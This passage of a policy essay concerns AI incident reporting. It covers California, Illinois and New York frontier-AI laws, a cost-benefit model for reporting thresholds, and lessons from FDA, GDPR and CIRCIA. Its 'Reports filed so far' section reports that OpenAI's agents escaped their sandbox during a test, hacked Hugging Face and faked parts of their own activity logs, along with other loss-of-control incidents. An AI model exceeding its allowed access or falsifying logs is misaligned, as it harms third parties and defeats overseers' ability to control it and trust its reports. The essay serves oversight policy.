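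Leaving out contractors is the most serious gap. AI companies often hire them to attack models and test for dangerous abilities, so they may be the first to see a problem. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of September 2025, late amendments removed contractors from the bill. Contractors who depend on one or two AI companies for work may have as much to lose as employees, though those with other clients may have less.

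The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit is a bigger deterrent. If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, she wins unless the developer proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. But an employee who uses the channel in good faith without reasonable cause for her belief may have no protection under this chapter if her identity is revealed.

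Illinois gives similar protection and also covers employees who report to its emergency management agency. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Morrison Foerster notes, but the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and people who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. In some cases, a contractor in New York has more protection than one in California, even though California's frontier law has a chapter on whistleblowers.

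### Mixing the channels

In a paper for CSET, the Georgetown research centre, Dixon and Frase argue that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each miss incidents when used alone, and that a country should run all three under one set of minimum standards. Mandatory reporting misses whatever the rule doesn't list. Voluntary reporting, which they studied in American healthcare, gives organisations little reason to take part. Citizen reporting depends on what the public notices.

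One example of citizen reporting is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help run using news stories that people submit. By September 2023 it held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, an average of about five per incident. A second public collection had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023, but it classified harm differently, which made the two hard to combine. Neither would contain an incident that no journalist had written about.

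State laws now require developers to report critical safety incidents and allow the public to report them. California and Illinois also encourage developers to report incidents with models too small for the duty to apply. But all of these channels use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Dixon and Frase wanted the voluntary and citizen channels to pick up new kinds of harm that the mandatory rule had missed, and channels limited to the same categories can't formally do that. The states could fix this without changing developers' duties by letting the public report any serious harm.

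Mixing channels also doesn't combine the evidence about a single incident. The proposal's independent investigator, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American air crashes, would be more useful for that. In the call-ranking case, it could compare the developer's logs, the dispatch centre's records and the hospital's notes. CSET repeated the recommendation in 2025 because some facts are not apparent when a company first reports. None of the three state laws creates such an investigator, which would need legal power to demand records, including from companies that had reported nothing.

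Dixon and Frase also suggest that AI systems could have something like a flight recorder that saves technical data about each incident. They acknowledge that companies would worry about trade secrets and security. Privacy is a harder problem, because a recorder that saved every conversation would hold many people's medical questions. It could instead save the model's version, its settings and a fingerprint of each conversation, which is a short code calculated from the text. If the woman with kidney failure had kept a copy of her chat, an investigator could recalculate the code and use it to find out which version of the model had answered her.

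## Too few reports and too many

Companies that have to decide whether to report an event within days, on partial evidence, will report some harmless events and fail to report some dangerous ones. If lawmakers lower the threshold, officials will learn of more dangerous events but will also have to read more reports of harmless ones. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

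### When a report is worth making

In a simple model, a report is worth making if

p × L × s > c

Here p is the chance that the event points to a real hazard, L is the loss if nobody acts on that hazard, s is the share of the loss that early notice can prevent, and c is the cost of writing and reviewing the report.

Suppose an AI coding agent deletes a customer's database, and the developer restores it from a backup. The numbers that follow are invented. There is a 1 per cent chance that the cause is a fault that will also hit other customers and cost them $50 million. Early notice would prevent 30 per cent of that loss. The report would cost $15,000 in the developer's staff time and $5,000 in officials' time.

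The expected benefit is 0.01 × $50 million × 0.3 = $150,000, against a cost of $20,000. The report is well worth making, although 99 times out of 100 it will lead nowhere. It would break even if the 1 per cent chance were only 0.13 per cent, or about one in 750.

The developer, however, bears only 5 per cent of the loss, through refunds and lost customers, so reporting would save it $7,500, which is less than its own paperwork costs. It may also expect a report to cost it another $100,000 on average in claims, lost sales and awkward questions.

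| Who is deciding | Loss counted | Cost counted | Reports if the chance of a real hazard is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone counting everybody's costs | $50 million | $20,000 | 0.13% |
| The developer, counting only paperwork | $2.5 million | $15,000 | 2% |
| The developer, also expecting trouble | $2.5 million | $115,000 | 15% |

Much of the $100,000 would go to someone else, such as a customer who wins compensation or a competitor who gains a sale, so it isn't a cost to society as a whole. (Legal fees are, and counting them would raise the first line a little.)

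The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If thieves copy a model's weights, the possible loss might be $10 billion. Even if early notice could prevent only a tenth of that loss, a report that costs $20,000 would be worth making if the chance of the loss were one in 50,000. This is the main argument for requiring reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt.

The model does not account for officials' limited time. Suppose a state office can read 1,000 reports a year. Under a strict threshold it receives 1,000, of which 10 point to real hazards, and it finds all 10. A looser threshold brings in 4,000 reports, of which 16 point to real hazards. If the staff read 1,000 of those at random, they will find about four.

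A lot depends on how officials sort the reports. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing California's frontier AI law, Ziosi (2026) counts the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

The other difficulty is that the company has to estimate p before it knows much. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticizes the state laws' deception category for this reason. The category applies only if an incident demonstrates increased catastrophic risk, and often nobody can tell whether it does without the information that a report is supposed to produce.

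A cheap first notice avoids much of this problem. If a short notice costs $500 and a full report $20,000, an office could take notices of 1,000 events and require full reports on the 50 that look worst for $1.5 million, compared with $20 million for 1,000 full reports. But the office would need the power to require those reports. The state laws require only a short statement and do not oblige developers to add to it, which is why Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers.

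### Device injuries that the FDA never hears about

Medical devices are the best-documented case of too few reports. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that less than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The more serious the problem, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report. Previously, only manufacturers had to.

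Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, reporting under the mandatory rules, submit 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database. The agency therefore depends heavily on the mandate, but nobody can calculate what share of injuries manufacturers report without knowing how many injuries there were.

Manufacturers also file reports late. In a 2025 BMJ study, Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturers' reports and found that about 9 per cent reached the FDA more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. The normal limit is 30 days. Three companies accounted for more than half of those late reports.

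The FDA's experience also shows how a remedy for too many reports can backfire. For about twenty years it let some device makers send periodic summaries of well-understood problems in place of individual public reports. In 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into a separate, non-public database since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database listed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the non-public one. A surgeon checking the public figures would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the programme in 2019.

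Summaries were a reasonable way to handle repetitive reports, but the agency was wrong to keep them from the public. California's anonymous annual summaries of AI incidents carry some of the same risk.

A reporting system can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A bird strike is easy to recognise, often leaves remains, and rarely embarrasses the pilot. Several groups can report it, including airport and air-traffic staff. AI harms mostly lack these advantages. For example, a patient who took a chatbot's bad advice may look like any other patient.

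### Breach notices that regulators did not need

Europe's privacy regulators have received too many reports. In its annual survey of January 2025, DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notifications a day under the GDPR, or more than 130,000 a year.

Companies report a lot partly because the law generally requires it in uncertain cases. The penalties also encourage reporting, since failing to notify can cost up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while an unnecessary notice takes a few hours.

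Within months of the law taking effect in May 2018, Britain's regulator was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an official that the breach did not need reporting. The regulator's deputy commissioner said some organisations were "over-reporting" to be transparent, to manage their own risk, or because they thought they had to report everything.

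Under the model, it may be tolerable for a third of reports to be unnecessary. Two of every three calls would then concern real breaches, and the other would be a short, unnecessary phone call. A threshold that produced no unnecessary reports would almost certainly miss many necessary ones.

The same wording also leads to very different reporting rates from country to country, which the total for Europe doesn't show. In DLA Piper's figures, the Netherlands reports more breaches than Germany, which has nearly five times as many people. The Dutch are unlikely to lose data five times as often per person, so either Dutch organisations report too much, German ones report too little, or both.

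The EU's financial-sector law, DORA, produces far fewer reports. Companies reported 3,383 major incidents in its first year, about nine a day, or one for every six or seven of the roughly 22,000 companies it covers. Supervisors can read that many reports, and the low volume suggests that the numerical thresholds filter out many incidents. It is harder to say whether they filter out the right ones, because the count leaves out every incident that a company classified as not major. One failure at a shared supplier could also appear many times, once for each bank affected.

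The European Commission's November 2025 proposal aims to make reporting easier as well as reduce the number of reports. It would raise the GDPR threshold and create a single portal for reports under several laws, including the GDPR, DORA and the cybersecurity directive NIS2. In the model, the portal lowers c and so makes more reports worthwhile, whereas the higher threshold reduces the number of reports.

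### The long argument over CIRCIA

The United States has spent almost five years deciding which cyber incidents companies must report. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write the rules. In April 2024, CISA published a proposal that would require companies to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

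The incident would have to be "substantial", which depends on the facts of each case, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. An incident could qualify if it badly damaged the secrecy, accuracy or availability of a company's data, made the company's operations much less safe or resilient, interrupted its business on a large scale, or came through a serious breach at another organisation.

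Much of the dispute has been about who would have to report. The proposal covers about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. Companies and members of Congress objected that this was too broad. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains that CISA took its sector descriptions from older planning documents, many from 2015, that were not written to define who should be regulated.

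In 2024 CISA expected about 210,000 reports by 2033, at a total cost to industry and government of about $2.6 billion, or roughly $12,000 a report. That is fewer reports than there are covered organisations, so many companies would never file one. They would still have to read the rule, work out whether it covered them and prepare. A broad rule can therefore be expensive even if its threshold is high and officials are never overwhelmed.

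The road-safety regulator's list of reportable crashes is much cheaper to apply. By its estimate, companies spend about two hours on each report.

The other complaint is duplication, because defence contractors and listed companies already report cyber incidents elsewhere, on different deadlines. CISA would accept a report made to another federal agency if the two agencies have an information-sharing agreement. In September, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

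CISA missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final CIRCIA rule, and then a target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Because CISA has taken so long to settle on the right threshold, CIRCIA does not yet require any reports.

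The final rule would probably do little about AI developers, because the duty falls on the organisation that suffers the incident.

### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries with established reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reviewed the literature on each and compared the systems on seven points, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, how far a danger must progress to be reportable, and what happens after a report arrives.

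They conclude that mandatory reporting works best for severe harm, with voluntary channels for everything else. Severe events are rare, so officials can read every report and follow up. Most lessons come from hazards and near misses, and the people who know about them may be pilots, nurses or customers whom no mandate covers.

Wei and Heim suggest requiring companies to send a quick notice of severe AI incidents and add the details after investigating. They also want well-defined thresholds, because vague ones let companies avoid reporting. When car makers were unsure which defect documents they had to hand over, some denied that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified.

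Their strongest evidence on wording is Kesari's 2023 study of American data breach laws. Laws that required companies to notify state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. A reporting duty can therefore help through deterrence as well as early warning, but the simple model above leaves out deterrence.

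Voluntary channels are harder to copy. The FAA runs at least eight programmes for different kinds of aviation worker, and it runs some of them with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. It also involved airlines and staff early in designing its best-known scheme. Few companies joined the similar railway scheme, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

People outside the industry rarely report problems to the government. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent, with some telling more than one. An AI regulator that relies on its own public form will miss most complaints, so it may do better to require companies to pass on patterns in the complaints they receive.

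The study has limits as a guide to thresholds. Wei and Heim chose industries with robust reporting systems, so it offers less evidence about why reporting never became established elsewhere. They leave open whether AI rules should use lists, outcomes or a general invitation to report anything. They also note that regulators may have reason to avoid reports if a large number would make the agency look bad.

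### Reports filed so far

Nobody outside government knows how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to California in 2026. The best evidence is about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, an incident the state thinks developers didn't have to report.

An official of the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified at an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

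The office's conclusion is defensible, but the facts were still emerging. Nobody was injured, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public information whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. A report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, published in late August after the hearing, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, but the incident would still have to demonstrate increased catastrophic risk.

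KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another argument that the law does not apply, which is that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the statute supports their reading. It exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skills.

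The state learned much more by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the security of its testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. If so, the public had heard of about a third of them. Most were presumably minor, and the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has been open about its efforts to fix the problem.

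No comparable figure exists for other developers, though Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents got into other organisations' systems. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or kept quiet about them.

California's aggregated figures are due every year from 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. They will cover incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. Since the office thinks the most famous AI incident of the year fell below the threshold, the number could easily be zero. Readers would then not know whether the year was safe, the threshold was too high, or companies had illegally failed to report. New York's first summary follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

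There is even less public evidence from the EU. OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, which appears to be the only publicly known report under Article 55 of the AI Act. The Act sets no date for publishing the number of reports, and there will be no Article 73 reports on high-risk systems before December 2027.

Governor Gavin Newsom has already moved to lower California's threshold. In September he asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to change the law.

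### Fines and secrecy

California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek the fine. If the deletion in the coding-agent example were reportable, reporting it would cost the developer $115,000 and save it $7,500, a net cost of $107,500. A $1 million fine would outweigh that cost only if the developer thought it had at least an 11 per cent chance of being caught and fined.

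That may be realistic for a public disaster, but not for an event recorded only in the developer's logs. And if a report might cost the developer a $20 million contract, the maximum fine would not be enough to deter it from staying silent, even if it were certain to be caught.

A daily fine is much stronger. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft federal bill with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If the fine applied to each day without a report, a developer that hid the deletion for 30 days would risk $30 million, and a 0.4 per cent chance of detection would make reporting cheaper. But very high fines encourage companies to report everything, as the GDPR's have, so they work best with a clear threshold. The draft would also have overridden the state frontier laws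 for three years.

Confidentiality also encourages reporting, by making it less costly to the company. If secrecy cut the expected cost of a report in the example from $100,000 to $20,000, a chance of being caught of only about 3 per cent would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. This is a good argument for California's decision to exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

Secrecy also means that fewer people can act on the reports. In the model, it lowers s, the share of the loss that early notice prevents. A state office that learns of a flaw in a widely used coding agent prevents no losses unless it can warn the other customers. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should be able to pass warnings to vulnerable companies and the public, and they criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of developers' internal risk assessments. They point out that the EU's AI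 Act lets European authorities share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials could learn about American models from Europe.

Without a reporting duty that binds every developer, a company that discloses an incident can end up worse off than one that stays silent. Arnold and Llerena warn that developers who volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those who don't. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face incident, let outside researchers examine part of it, and now faces a lawsuit. Its rivals may see this as a reason not to disclose, though the suit concerns OpenAI's safeguards, not its openness, and Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI came forward.

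OpenAI opposed California's stricter 2024 bill but asked the state in August to strengthen its current law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. One reason may be that a company that already discloses its incidents loses little from a mandate and gains if its competitors must disclose theirs.
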